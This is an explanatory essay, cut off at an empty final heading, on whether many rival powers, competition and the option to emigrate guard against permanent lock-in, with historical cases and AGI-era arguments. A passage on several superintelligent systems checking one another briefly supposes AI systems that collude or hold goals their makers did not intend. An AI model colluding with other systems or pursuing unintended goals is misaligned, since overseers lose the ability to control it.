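# Multipolarity, competition and exit as safeguards against permanent lock-in

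## What does it mean to say that many rivals protect the world from permanent lock-in?

No political order has yet proved permanent. Empires broke up, dynasties died out and constitutions gave way to others. Writers on the long-term future say this turnover could end through *lock-in*, an event after which some important feature of the future has far fewer possible outcomes than before. They worry most about a worldwide dictatorship that never falls and a set of bad values that nobody in power will ever give up. Some thinkers hold that the best protection is a world of many independent powers, with no one in charge of the whole. In such a world, others can defeat a bad arrangement, outperform it or shelter people from it, and past regimes often fell for these reasons.

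The idea is much older than the terms now used for it. David Hume and Immanuel Kant both preferred separate states to one universal monarchy. The idea has gained new importance because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all human work at least as well and as cheaply as people. Several researchers think AGI could let a government preserve itself and its aims for far longer than any human institution has managed.

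### Lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most widely used definition. It was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Under this definition, a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have more than a trivial probability. The probabilities are roughly those that an observer would assign after watching millions of civilizations like ours.

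Human extinction meets this definition. So does a future in which many independent groups set off to colonize space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently impossible. A permanently divided world is therefore a form of lock-in, and anyone who recommends division as a safeguard has to say which features of the future it is meant to keep open.

Lock-in usually refers to values. Finnveden and colleagues define *global value lock-in* as an event before which powerful actors might come to hold many different values, and after which they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. A lock-in that lasted only millions of years would still matter if it had a large effect on how good the future is.

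Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) uses the word differently. In the passage that Finnveden and colleagues quote, lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilization's future are "almost impossible to change". Ord's definition depends on whether people are able to change the future, while theirs depends on how likely change is. Suppose an immortal ruler could dissolve the regime tomorrow but has a character that makes it almost certain they never will. This clearly counts as lock-in on the probabilistic definition, but whether it does on Ord's depends on whether the ruler is among the people whose abilities matter. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled views of a people who have thought for a long time and would still listen to a new argument.

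In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls their definition the best available but finds the term awkward. The definition sets no threshold for "notable" uncertainty, so no sharp line separates lock-in from the ordinary way early events shape later ones.

Neither definition depends on how many powers there are. Two hundred states could be in global value lock-in if they all held the same few values and were sure to keep them. MacAskill points out that a world dictator might later cede power or have a change of heart, though he thinks a dictator is more likely to entrench themselves. The claim about rivals is that dividing power helps to keep values open to change.

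### Singletons, poles and exits

A world of rivals contrasts with a *singleton*, a term that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The concept is broader than world government. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify, and so could a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on everyone else. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

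A *multipolar order* is a world in which three or more independent powers are each too strong for any other to command. In a *bipolar order*, two powers are far stronger than all the rest. People often use "multipolar" loosely for any world without a singleton, which obscures how little choice a bipolar order may offer. A person or a small country that dislikes one bloc may have only one alternative, and perhaps not a good one.

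An arrangement is *contestable* if a rival, a newcomer or a dissatisfied member could still displace or change it. Economists apply the word to markets, where even a monopolist may have to behave well if a competitor could easily enter. Having many powers does not guarantee contestability, because if ten powers cannot affect one another, nothing in any of them is contestable from outside. The economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to decline in an organization or state: *exit*, which means leaving, and *voice*, which means complaining from within. People under a singleton might have plenty of voice, but they could not exit, because there would be nowhere else to go.

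### The argument

Although Bostrom does not champion divided power, he gave one of the clearest accounts of how it protects the world from lock-in. If one state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, he observed, competitors may overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Foreign technology may also filter in, and more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of these processes would operate in a bad singleton.

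To get from that list to the claim that rivalry is the best safeguard takes four premises:

1. Rivals, or at least refuges, survive for as long as the protection is needed.
2. They differ from one another in ways that matter.
3. Pressure, example or migration can carry change from one to another.
4. Nothing else protects as well.

If rivals survive, differ and can affect one another, a bad arrangement in any one place can still be challenged. All three conditions are necessary. A refuge with no influence on the outside still saves its own inhabitants, which matters a good deal, but it does not reform anyone else. The argument needs its final premise to show that rivalry is the *best* protection, and a critic can accept everything before that premise and still prefer another safeguard.

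### Older and newer defenders

Hume defended part of this argument, though his texts are more guarded than his reputation as a theorist of the balance of power suggests. A balance of power is a distribution of strength, maintained by alliances, that stops any one power from dominating the rest. In *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), Hume held that the maxim of preserving this balance rests on "common sense and obvious reasoning". He found the principle at work in Greece, where other states allied against each leading state, and among Alexander's successors, who combined to stop one of them, Antigonus, from ruling them all. His model statesman was Hiero, king of Syracuse, the only prince in Roman history who he thought seemed to understand the principle. Hiero was an ally of Rome but sent help to Carthage to preserve a counterweight to Rome. Rome's other neighbors let it subdue them one after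 another, and some helped. Rome's rise is an early case against the premise that rivals survive, since a balance holds only while states are willing to maintain it.

Hume made a separate argument about difference and its spread in another essay, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences* (2022). He wrote that division into small states favors learning because it stops the progress of both authority and power. Neighboring states trade and exchange arts, but each is too jealous of the others to accept their judgments on art or argument without scrutiny. This condition is demanding because the states have to be close enough to learn from one another and proud enough not to copy wholesale.

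Kant's support was more reluctant. In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his 1795 essay on perpetual peace, he granted that separate neighboring states are in a state of war unless a federation restrains them, but he still preferred this to their merger under one superior power. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that the result is a "soulless despotism" that stifles the seeds of the good and then falls into anarchy. He thought differences of language and religion keep peoples apart, and he hoped for a peace based on a balance of forces in lively competition. But in the main text of the essay, he called a world republic correct in theory and offered a league of free states as a substitute because states would not accept such a republic.

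Neither Kant nor Hume feared a *permanent* empire. Kant expected despotism to collapse. Hume thought enormous monarchies were probably destructive to human nature, but wrote that their downfall "never can be very distant from their establishment". He reasoned that nobles would not leave the court to serve on remote frontiers, so the state's defense would pass to mercenaries with no attachment to it, who would turn on the prince. The modern argument concerns an empire that might not fall. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if AGI systems sharing a regime's goals did the work of soldiers and officials, the regime would no longer depend on human supporters who might desert it. Hume's case for the balance of power would then be stronger than he knew, because the empire it is meant to prevent would no longer collapse on its own.

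Among present-day defenders, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, argued in December 2025 for spreading technology and control over it more widely, so that no one center of power outgrows the others. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay by a writer at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on emerging technology, takes a milder position. It lists value lock-in, stagnation and internal corruption among the dangers of centralized AI, and concludes that decentralized futures deserve far more study than they get, but not that they are safer.

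### Where the objections strike

Bostrom cites a historical trend as a reason to doubt that rivals will survive. Social organization has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and then international bodies. He thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, and that it might then remain stable forever. The trend alone is weak evidence, since it fits equally well with a world that settles into a few continental blocs. MacAskill gives a more specific reason. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, capability may grow super-exponentially, so that even a small lead soon becomes decisive. He expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all others.

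Finnveden and colleagues note that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a yearly probability *p*, the chance that it has not entered one after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1 percent, that chance is about 37 percent after a thousand years and less than one in 20,000 after ten thousand. The yearly probability could change over time, but a safeguard that merely lowers it only delays lock-in. To protect permanently, the safeguard would have to drive the probability toward zero.

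Another objection is that even if many powers survive, they will not stay different. Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton could form if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values. Competition might also remove the differences by leaving only the values that help their holders grow. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised a similar doubt about whether those with good values can compete with rivals that care only about expansion.

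MacAskill argues that if defending territory came to take far fewer resources than attacking it, and this persisted, a balance of power could last indefinitely and conquest would no longer spread change between powers. Example and migration might also stop spreading it. He expects that a future dictatorship could design its population to endorse the regime, and such people would presumably not want to imitate a happier neighbor or move there.

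There are two main replies to the remaining premise, that nothing else protects as well. The first is that rivalry has dangers of its own. Bostrom argues that a singleton could prevent arms races and other destructive contests that independent powers may be unable to stop. The second is that a singleton could keep itself open to change. Bostrom suggests that it might deliberately maintain a variety of societies inside its borders, and Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that could be changed only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. These designs deserve to be taken seriously, but they depend on the singleton being good to begin with, and people want a safeguard mainly in case it isn't. MacAskill concedes that even a benign world government would lose the outside pressure that has historically pushed institutions to change.

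### States, firms and AI systems

Much of the disagreement comes from people counting different things. Hume and Kant counted states. A paper from the policy institute Chatham House, covering trends of 2025 and early 2026, looks at an industry instead. It argues that the AI market may become more multipolar and fragmented, making it harder for one or two actors to dominate. In a draft on the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how many superintelligent systems will shape the future, and call the outcome unipolar if only one does.

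The number of rival companies can differ from the number of rival governments. A country with twenty competing AI companies is still one power in a war, and its government could nationalize all twenty. A single company could also supply every government on Earth. Change spreads differently among companies than among states, too. A customer can often leave a firm by canceling a contract, but a citizen needs another country's permission to settle there. A failed firm usually goes bankrupt without bloodshed, while a failed state may have an army. Rapid turnover among companies is therefore poor evidence about governments. Evidence about national governments, in turn, does not necessarily apply to a world government. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* cites a historical correlation between unipolar governance and totalitarianism, but no world government has ever existed, so any such evidence comes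 from regimes that had neighbors.

The problem is sharpest with AI systems. Introducing an interview recorded in September 2025, Luisa Rodriguez said that if there are only a handful of superintelligent systems, "those few minds will effectively control everything", including robot armies and the information people see. Suppose that fifty governments all ran copies of one model. They would have separate armies, but any flaw in the model's values would be present in all of them at once, and a refugee from one country would find the same model in charge in the next. Conversely, one government could run several systems of unrelated design and use them to check one another. A reader commenting on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that such systems seem less likely to collude, and that having several raises the chance that at least one has the goals its makers intended. Having several also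 raises the chance that at least one has unintended goals, so whether it is worth the risk depends on how much damage a single bad system can do before the others stop it.

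## How have outside rivals undone entrenched regimes in the past?

Outsiders have undone entrenched regimes by conquering them, by frightening them into changing, and by having visibly better lives in neighboring countries. Conquest can succeed whatever a regime's rulers and officials feel, but the other two methods work only if those people can feel fear or envy. This limit would matter more if AI systems took over the officials' work.

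### Conquest

The Nazis spoke of a thousand-year Reich, but foreign armies ended their rule after twelve years. Little inside Germany threatened them. They had banned the other parties, and the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 failed. But by attacking its neighbors, the regime gave stronger states a reason to fight. Those states together outproduced Germany, then occupied it and dissolved its government. The Western Allies oversaw a return to free elections in their zones, while the Soviet Union set up another dictatorship in its own.

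Finnveden and colleagues recount how Spanish conquistadors and their native allies destroyed the Aztec empire, which had dominated central Mexico for about a century. The most important ally was Tlaxcala, a neighboring state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades but could not defeat them. Defeating them took Spanish steel and horses, as well as a smallpox epidemic. The conquest replaced one entrenched regime with another, Spanish colonial rule, which lasted three centuries.

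Outside rivals can overthrow a regime even if they are no freer than it is, because they need only have hostile interests. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a page by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, counts them among the regimes that fell to military defeat. The army that drove them out came from Vietnam, another one-party communist state. But the Khmer Rouge had raided Vietnam, just as Germany, Italy and Japan had attacked their neighbors before the Second World War. Foreign armies have much less reason to remove a tyranny that does not attack its neighbors, and no foreign army overthrew Stalin or Mao.

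### Forced adaptation

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries. It had no foreign enemy to arm against, and its military technology stood still. The historian David Howell has shown that villagers kept many guns to drive animals off their crops, so Finnveden and colleagues go too far when they write, following the geographer Jared Diamond, that Japan almost completely suppressed guns in this period.

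The threat of a foreign war brought down a political order in Japan that was some 250 years old, although the war never took place. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with an American fleet and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun's government could not repel the ships, so it signed a treaty the next year. It then began to rearm, and so did the lords of several large domains. The concessions discredited the shogunate, and in 1868 some of the newly armed domains overthrew it. The new rulers abolished the domains, conscripted commoners and ended the hereditary privileges of the samurai.

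Military rivalry of this kind forces a state to change whatever it must to compete. Japan's new leaders copied foreign armies, railways and law codes because these made the country strong, and within a few decades the state they built was conquering its neighbors. The rivalry kept Japan's institutions open to change, but it did not tend to make them more decent.

### Loss of faith

The economist Bryan Caplan has described how a regime can lose its resolve without any direct threat. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008; excerpts posted on Econlib, 2005), he asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. He thinks their main weakness, apart from military defeat, was succession, because a regime stays totalitarian only if each new leader is as committed as the last.

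Outside rivals make it hard for a totalitarian state to keep producing leaders who believe in its system. A state that shares the world with freer ones has to keep up with them, so it must let some of its elite, from which future leaders come, study foreign science, trade abroad and read foreign news. They notice that people elsewhere are richer and happier, some of them stop believing in the system, and eventually a doubter reaches the top. A regime could prevent this by sealing its elite off, but then it would fall dangerously behind. Khrushchev's retreat from Stalinism, Deng Xiaoping's market reforms and Gorbachev's liberalization all followed a change of leader.

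A world government would not face this dilemma. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Caplan said it would have eliminated "all outside comparison groups, all outside checks", along with the need for economic growth to support an army. He puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism within the next thousand years at 5 percent. 80,000 Hours thinks this is much too high, partly because a tyranny can last a long time without being perpetual.

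Soviet history fits Caplan's account fairly well. In 1919 Lenin wrote that higher productivity would decide the victory of the new system, which invited comparison with capitalist economies. Popov (2014) points out in *How the Soviet Elite Lost Faith in Socialism in the 1980s* that Soviet development looked extremely impressive until the 1970s. By 1989, when Boris Yeltsin visited a Houston supermarket, the comparison was no longer encouraging, and he later wrote of his despair for the Soviet people. The timing suggests that a freer neighbor does little to unsettle a regime until the neighbor is also clearly doing better by a standard that the regime's own elite accepts.

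A reader commenting on Econlib (2010) offered a competing explanation, that glasnost, Gorbachev's relaxation of censorship, confronted Communists with the crimes of their own party. If so, the damaging comparison was between the party and its ideals, and no foreign country was needed. But Gorbachev was a doubting successor when he chose glasnost, so both explanations can be true.

North Korea is a harder case for Caplan. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 beside a much richer country that speaks the same language, and power has passed twice from father to son without much softening. Isolation has left the country far behind in wealth, as Caplan describes, but the family has accepted this and concentrated on weapons. Another of Caplan's readers observed that external enemies can even help despots by giving them an excuse to take extraordinary powers, as American hostility did for Castro.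 Rivals' influence was also limited in China, where leaders learned from richer economies but kept the one-party state.

### Europe's divisions

Hume's idea that neighboring small states favor learning has grown into a broader historical thesis that modern economic growth began in Europe because nobody managed to unite it. The historian Walter Scheidel argues for this thesis in *Escape from Rome* (2019). He compares what share of the population the largest state ruled in different parts of the Old World over more than two thousand years. He then examines later chances to rebuild an empire on Rome's scale, from Justinian's reconquests to Napoleon, and concludes that small changes to history would not have been enough for any of them to succeed. He considers lasting division necessary for Europe's later growth because it meant that no single ruler could shut down an experiment everywhere.

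In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr treats early modern Europe as a market for ideas and follows the thinkers who competed in it. Thinkers who displeased one ruler could move to another's territory or publish there. Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in Paris, and John Locke took refuge in the Dutch Republic. Mokyr adds that political division would have achieved little without the Republic of Letters, the network of correspondence and print that connected scholars across borders and carried arguments back to the places that had rejected them.

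Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, ask why China was so often united and Europe so rarely. A single authority ruled China for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800, while the number of states in Europe rose from 37 in 600 to 114 in 1300. They attribute the difference to the direction of invasion, since China's serious threats came from the steppe to the north and Europe's came from several sides.

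The model treats a continent as a line ruled by either one empire or two competing states. Invaders attack at one end or both, and do less damage the farther they get from the frontier. Each state chooses a capital and builds an army of strength *M*, at a cost that rises with the square of *M*. At a distance *t* from the capital, the army's strength falls to *M* − *βt*², where *β* measures how quickly strength declines with distance. A state that leaves too many people unprotected faces revolution.

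If a severe threat comes from only one end of the continent, the state nearest to it has to pay for defense out of half the continent's revenue while also competing with the state behind it. An empire could build the same army with twice the revenue, so unity is more likely to last. If threats come from both ends and *β* is large, two states can defend the frontiers more cheaply than an empire, whose single army has to cover both from a distant center.

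Ko and colleagues tested the first half of this using time series of nomadic attacks on China. Each additional attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point increase in the long-run probability of unification, and China suffered about 2.5 attacks per decade. They also find that both systems had drawbacks. Competing states arm against one another even when no outsider threatens them, which keeps taxes high. The Chinese empire taxed less and grew faster in peacetime, but its collapses were worse. Before 1750, China had five wars with estimated death tolls above five million, compared with two in Europe.

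This result is more relevant to survival than to openness to change. In the model, division spreads the risk of invasion, but the model doesn't include bad laws or suppressed ideas. It also implies that Europe's advantage was temporary. Ko and colleagues expect *β* to have been larger before modern transport, and the case for having many armies weakens as armies reach farther.

An earlier draft, *Divided Europe; Unified China*, acknowledges critics of the broader thesis, such as the historians Bin Wong and Kenneth Pomeranz, who think that others have exaggerated the institutional differences between Europe and China. For much of history China was the most economically developed region in the world, usually as a unified empire. India was divided for long periods and did not industrialize first. Because there is only one industrial revolution to explain, historians cannot easily separate the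 effect of division from the effects of coal, colonies, religion or luck. Division plausibly helped Europe, especially by protecting dissenters, but the evidence does not show that division is generally enough.

### A hard case: Atlantic slavery

Rivalry does not reliably expose bad arrangements, as Atlantic slavery shows. Portugal, Spain, the Netherlands, Britain, France and Denmark competed fiercely for three centuries and had different religions and forms of government, but all of them traded in slaves. Slave ships carried off about 12.5 million Africans. Competition probably helped the trade grow, because a state that stayed out would have left the profits of sugar to its enemies.

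The challenge to slavery came largely from enslaved people and campaigners. In 1791 enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, began the revolt that created Haiti. Rivalry between states helped them, because France was at war with Spain and Britain, and French officials declared emancipation in 1793 partly to win the rebels over. In Britain, Quakers and other campaigners used petitions and worked through Parliament, which banned the slave trade in 1807. Economists and historians have argued over whether the slave economy was failing by then. Eric Williams, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), held that the British sugar colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) with trade figures showing that they were still thriving. If Drescher is right, economic competition would not have ended the trade soon.

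Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, but its example did not spread quickly. Slave ships carried more than two million people across the Atlantic after that year, mostly under the flags of countries that had taken over the trade Britain gave up. British force did more than British example to suppress the trade. After 1815 no other navy could match Britain's, and over the following decades its patrols seized about 1,600 slave ships and freed about 150,000 people. Other countries' independence limited what the patrols could do. The United States refused until 1862 to let British officers search its ships, so slavers flew the American flag. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbors to attack slave ships, Brazil passed a ban that it actually enforced, and a traffic of roughly 50,000 people a year almost vanished within three years.

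In the case of slavery, the premise that rivals differ in ways that matter therefore failed for centuries, and it became true only when people inside one of the powers changed its policy. The premise that change can cross borders was more accurate, but abolition spread mainly because Britain's navy was superior, and an even balance of power would have prevented that superiority. A defender of rivalry can fairly answer that Britain was still one state among many. A world government in 1750 would almost certainly have permitted slavery, and abolitionists would have had to win over the whole of it at once. With many powers, they had more places to start, though after winning in one they needed unequal power to spread abolition to the others.

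### Other sources of change, and which of them AI could remove

Foreign intervention is one of four sources of past instability that Finnveden and colleagues discuss, along with the aging and death of leaders and citizens, new technology that favors new values, and internal revolt. They argue that AGI could weaken all four, so the fall of every past regime is poor evidence that future ones must fall.

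Bryan Caplan and Anders Sandberg disagree about how much aging limits authoritarian rule. Caplan has estimated an 80 percent chance that an unaging Stalin would still be ruling Russia. Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a lower estimate of aging's effect in an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. He had fitted a statistical model to databases of political leaders to estimate how age changes their hazard rate, the chance that a leader still in power loses it in the next period. Authoritarian rulers lasted about 12 years on average, and he estimated that without aging they would last only four years more. Most lose power to the dangerous people around them long before they would die of old age.

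The rulers Caplan cares about may differ from the average. Stalin had already killed or intimidated his competitors, and rulers like him, who would otherwise die in office, have the most to gain from not aging. Sandberg's figure also applies only while the people who threaten a ruler are still there. As a rough calculation, if the risk of a ruler's tenure ending is the same every year, an average of 16 years without aging implies a yearly risk of about 6 percent. If AI also removed nine-tenths of that risk, the average would rise to 160 years. Ending aging adds little by itself, but it could add a great deal once the other threats are gone.

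AI could remove many of those threats. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish revolts that succeed because soldiers or officials join in or stand aside from those that succeed despite their opposition. Loyal AI systems in those jobs would prevent the first kind, and a large enough advantage in force would prevent the second. But technology also gives dissidents tools such as encrypted messages. New inventions have often changed values because some groups could use them better than others, as farming favored hierarchical societies. Finnveden and colleagues expect this effect to weaken because an AI system could pursue almost any goal equally well, provided people first learn how to give AI systems the goals they intend.

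Foreign rivals are the one source of change that a government cannot remove by automating its own country alone. It would have to dominate its rivals or merge with them. But automation could still block two of the ways rivals have brought about change. A regime in Japan's position could adopt every foreign weapon without relying on new classes of people who might overthrow it. And seeing a richer neighbor would not demoralize officials who were AI systems with fixed goals. That would leave conquest, which is the most destructive way and the least likely to be used against a regime that does not expand abroad.

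Caplan's dilemma might survive in another form, however. Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that AI systems' goals could be stored without error than that the systems would keep those goals while learning new things. A cautious regime could reset its systems often, keep them away from ideas that might change them or, in the extreme, halt philosophy and technological progress altogether. A world government could do this without falling behind a rival, but a state with competitors might not be able to, because their AI systems could learn what it kept from its own and use that knowledge against it.

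## When does the option to leave restrain those in power?

A rival state can restrain a regime without using military force if it takes in the people who want to leave. The regime then has to treat its people well enough to keep them, or stop them from leaving. But the threat of departures works only if rulers would be worse off without the people who go. Departures can also weaken the people who stay and want change.

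### When the critics leave first

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) began with the puzzle of why the Nigerian railways ran badly even though trucks competed with them for long-distance freight, where railways usually have the advantage. The railways could draw on the public treasury, so losing customers did them little harm, and the shippers who switched to trucks were the ones who cared most about good service. Without the trucks, those shippers would have complained until somebody acted. Hirschman saw the same danger in public schools, where the parents who would fight hardest for improvements are often the first to move their children to private ones. Some people stay and complain when they could leave, out of an attachment Hirschman called loyalty, and this gives their complaints, which he called voice, more time to work.

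Data on airlines fit the idea that people complain more when they have fewer alternatives. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) found that people sent major US airlines more tweets when service got worse, especially in markets that the airline dominated.

Hirschman also had a personal reason to think about who stays behind. He left Germany in 1933, soon after Hitler took power. Heins (2020) quotes a later preface in which Hirschman recalled that most young Jews emigrated, as he did, and left a severely weakened community behind. He saw no realistic chance of anyone protesting effectively, but he still traced the book to "a carefully repressed sense of guilt".

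### East Germany

About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and skilled, and the government built the Berlin Wall to stop the loss. It still let about 25,000 people a year emigrate from 1962 to 1988, according to *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (Michel, Miller and Peters, 2023). The paper examined more than 500 randomly chosen emigration applications and found that officials were more likely to approve active opponents of the regime and less likely to approve professionals. Pensioners, whose work the economy no longer needed, could also leave more easily. Because this policy rewarded opposition, officials spied on or imprisoned many of the opponents who applied, to discourage others from imitating them. By choosing who may leave, a government can therefore cause the loss of critics that worried Hirschman.

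Such controls are common. Michel and colleagues found that about two-thirds of autocracies used exit visas, no-travel lists or other restrictions in the fifteen years to 2020. A more attractive neighbor can also lead a regime to punish departures more harshly instead of governing better. Using East Germany's secret prisoner database, Horz and Marbach found that the number of people jailed for trying to cross the border rose as economic opportunities in West Germany grew.

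In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans escaped across it. What followed led Hirschman to revise his earlier view in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993). Exit and voice had previously worked mainly as alternatives, but in 1989 flight and protest grew together and brought down the regime. Some demonstrators in Leipzig shouted "We want out", while others shouted "We're staying here", which activists later told Hirschman could mean "You won't get rid of us". According to the political scientist Lohmann, protesters marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays, and turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on November 6, three days before the Wall opened.

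In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, Pfaff (2006) argues that the flight of East Germans gave those who stayed a focal point for protest. People who had hidden their discontent could now see how many others shared it. Pfaff thinks this effect has a limit, because if too many people leave, too few potential protesters remain.

East Germans had two advantages that few people under dictatorships have. West Germany treated them as its own citizens, so they did not need permission to settle there. The Soviet Union also did not send in troops in 1989, although it had done so when East Germans rebelled in 1953. Poland's communists gave up power in 1989 without a comparable exodus, so exit may have affected how fast East Germany collapsed more than whether it did.

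### Choosing among many governments

Most East Germans had one realistic destination, whereas Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, imagined people choosing among many local governments. He wanted to solve a problem in public finance, which is that people have a reason to understate how much they value parks or police because they hope to enjoy them while others pay. But if people can move to the town whose taxes and services they like best, their choice reveals what they want.

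Tiebout's model assumes that people move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. Jobs do not limit where they live, because everyone lives on dividends. One town's services neither help nor harm its neighbors. Some resource in each town is fixed, such as the length of its beach, so each town has an ideal size at which services cost the least per resident. Towns below that size try to attract newcomers, and towns above it try to shed residents. People sort themselves among the towns, so no town has to change its policies to please anybody.

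*The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024) describes a stronger conclusion that others have drawn, that competition for residents will drive out local governments that are inefficient or exploit their position. The evidence for this is mixed. Wallace Oates found in 1969 that house prices in New Jersey towns were higher where schools spent more and lower where property taxes were higher, which suggests that buyers compare towns. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* draws on a survey of over 500 households to argue that a minority of well-informed movers may be enough to make towns compete, which would benefit all their residents. Caroline Hoxby reported in 2000 that American metropolitan areas with more school districts had better school results at lower cost, but Jesse Rothstein argued in 2007 that this finding did not hold up under reasonable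 changes to the data and methods.

The economist James Buchanan saw free movement as a cause of inefficiency, according to *The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs' and Tiebout's…*. For example, a newcomer may crowd the beach without paying for the inconvenience to others.

The philosopher Robert Nozick made a moral case for exit in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people differ too much for any single community to be ideal for all of them, so utopia should be a framework in which people can found whatever communities they like, join any that will accept them, and leave. A community could be communist or strictly religious as long as its members were free to leave. But Nozick's framework needs a central authority to stop communities from attacking one another and to enforce the right to leave. Residents of American towns have such an authority in their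 national government. A multipolar order has none, so if a state closes its borders, there may be no one able to make it reopen them.

The right to leave is also worth much less to children and the poor. Nozick acknowledged that somebody would have to make sure children knew about life in other communities, and that their own community might object. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), Hume denied that a poor peasant who knew no foreign language and lived from day to day on small wages had a "free choice to leave his country". Paying for a move can help a great deal. In the 1990s an American experiment, Moving to Opportunity, offered housing vouchers to families in very poor neighborhoods. Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz found in 2016 that children whose families used a voucher to move to a better-off area before they turned thirteen earned 31 percent more in their mid-twenties.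 Those families had their rent covered and stayed in the same country. International migrants also need a government willing to admit them, unless they can settle somewhere unclaimed, such as space.

Nozick compared communities seeking members to firms seeking workers, and reasoned that competition would give each person roughly what they added to a community. An engineer whom every community wants would do well under this arrangement, but someone whose contribution nobody needs would get nothing.

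### What a departure costs a ruler

A ruler has a reason to make concessions to people who might leave, worth up to what the ruler would lose if they left. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) analyzes this bargaining as a game. The government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, perhaps through a tax. The citizen can accept the loss, leave, or protest, which reduces her payoff by *c*. Leaving is worth *E* to her, and accepting the loss is worth 0. Her loyalty, which includes her work and political support, is worth *L* to the government.

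If she protests and the government gives in, it returns what it took and keeps her loyalty, so it ends up with *L*. If it ignores her and she leaves, it has 1. If it ignores her and she stays, it has 1 + *L*. It will give in only if she would leave if ignored (*E* > 0) and it values her loyalty more than what it took (*L* > 1). An open border can satisfy the first condition but has no effect on the second.

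A ruler will concede no more than they would lose if people left, and may concede less. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, members who have a say in policy receive a share of what the organization gains by keeping them.

Suppose a ruler wants to give his family a monopoly that would bring him $300 million a year, and 50,000 people would emigrate in response. Each of them pays $12,000 a year in taxes and uses $2,000 worth of public services. Their departure would cost him 50,000 × $10,000, or $500 million a year, so he drops the plan. In the model's terms, *L* is 500/300, or about 1.7.

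Now suppose AI does most of the work, and the same people earn so little that each pays only $2,500 in taxes. Losing all of them would cost the ruler $25 million, so *L* falls to about 0.08 and he goes ahead, even though the border is as open as before and just as many people leave. If each paid only $1,000, their departure would save him $50 million, and he might encourage them to go. East Germany built a wall because it needed its workers, but a ruler who didn't need them could let them leave without losing anything.

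Countries with automated economies would also need fewer immigrants, so people might find it easier to leave one country but harder to enter another. On the other hand, automation could make Tiebout's assumption that people live on dividends more realistic. If people lived on income from shares in AI companies, no job would tie them to a place, and governments would want to attract them as taxpayers. But if they lived instead on payments from their own government, that government would save money whenever one of them left.

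The same distinction matters for taxes on spending. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) start from the principle that governments today should raise money mainly by taxing earnings and consumption, then consider a stage in which labor matters less but people are still the main consumers. A government that taxed people's spending at that stage would still lose revenue when they left, unless it had given them the money they spent.

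The model may understate the power of voice. It assumes that citizens have already organized, but people often organize most readily against a grievance that none of them can escape alone, such as a sharp rise in the price of fuel or water. Protest can also warn a government that it has misjudged the public mood before anyone leaves or rebels. Clark and colleagues define exit broadly enough to include voting against the government, which makes it easier for them to conclude that voice needs to be backed by exit. A strike loses its force if machines can do the strikers' work, but a vote keeps its legal force even when the voter's job disappears.

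### What oil states suggest about automation

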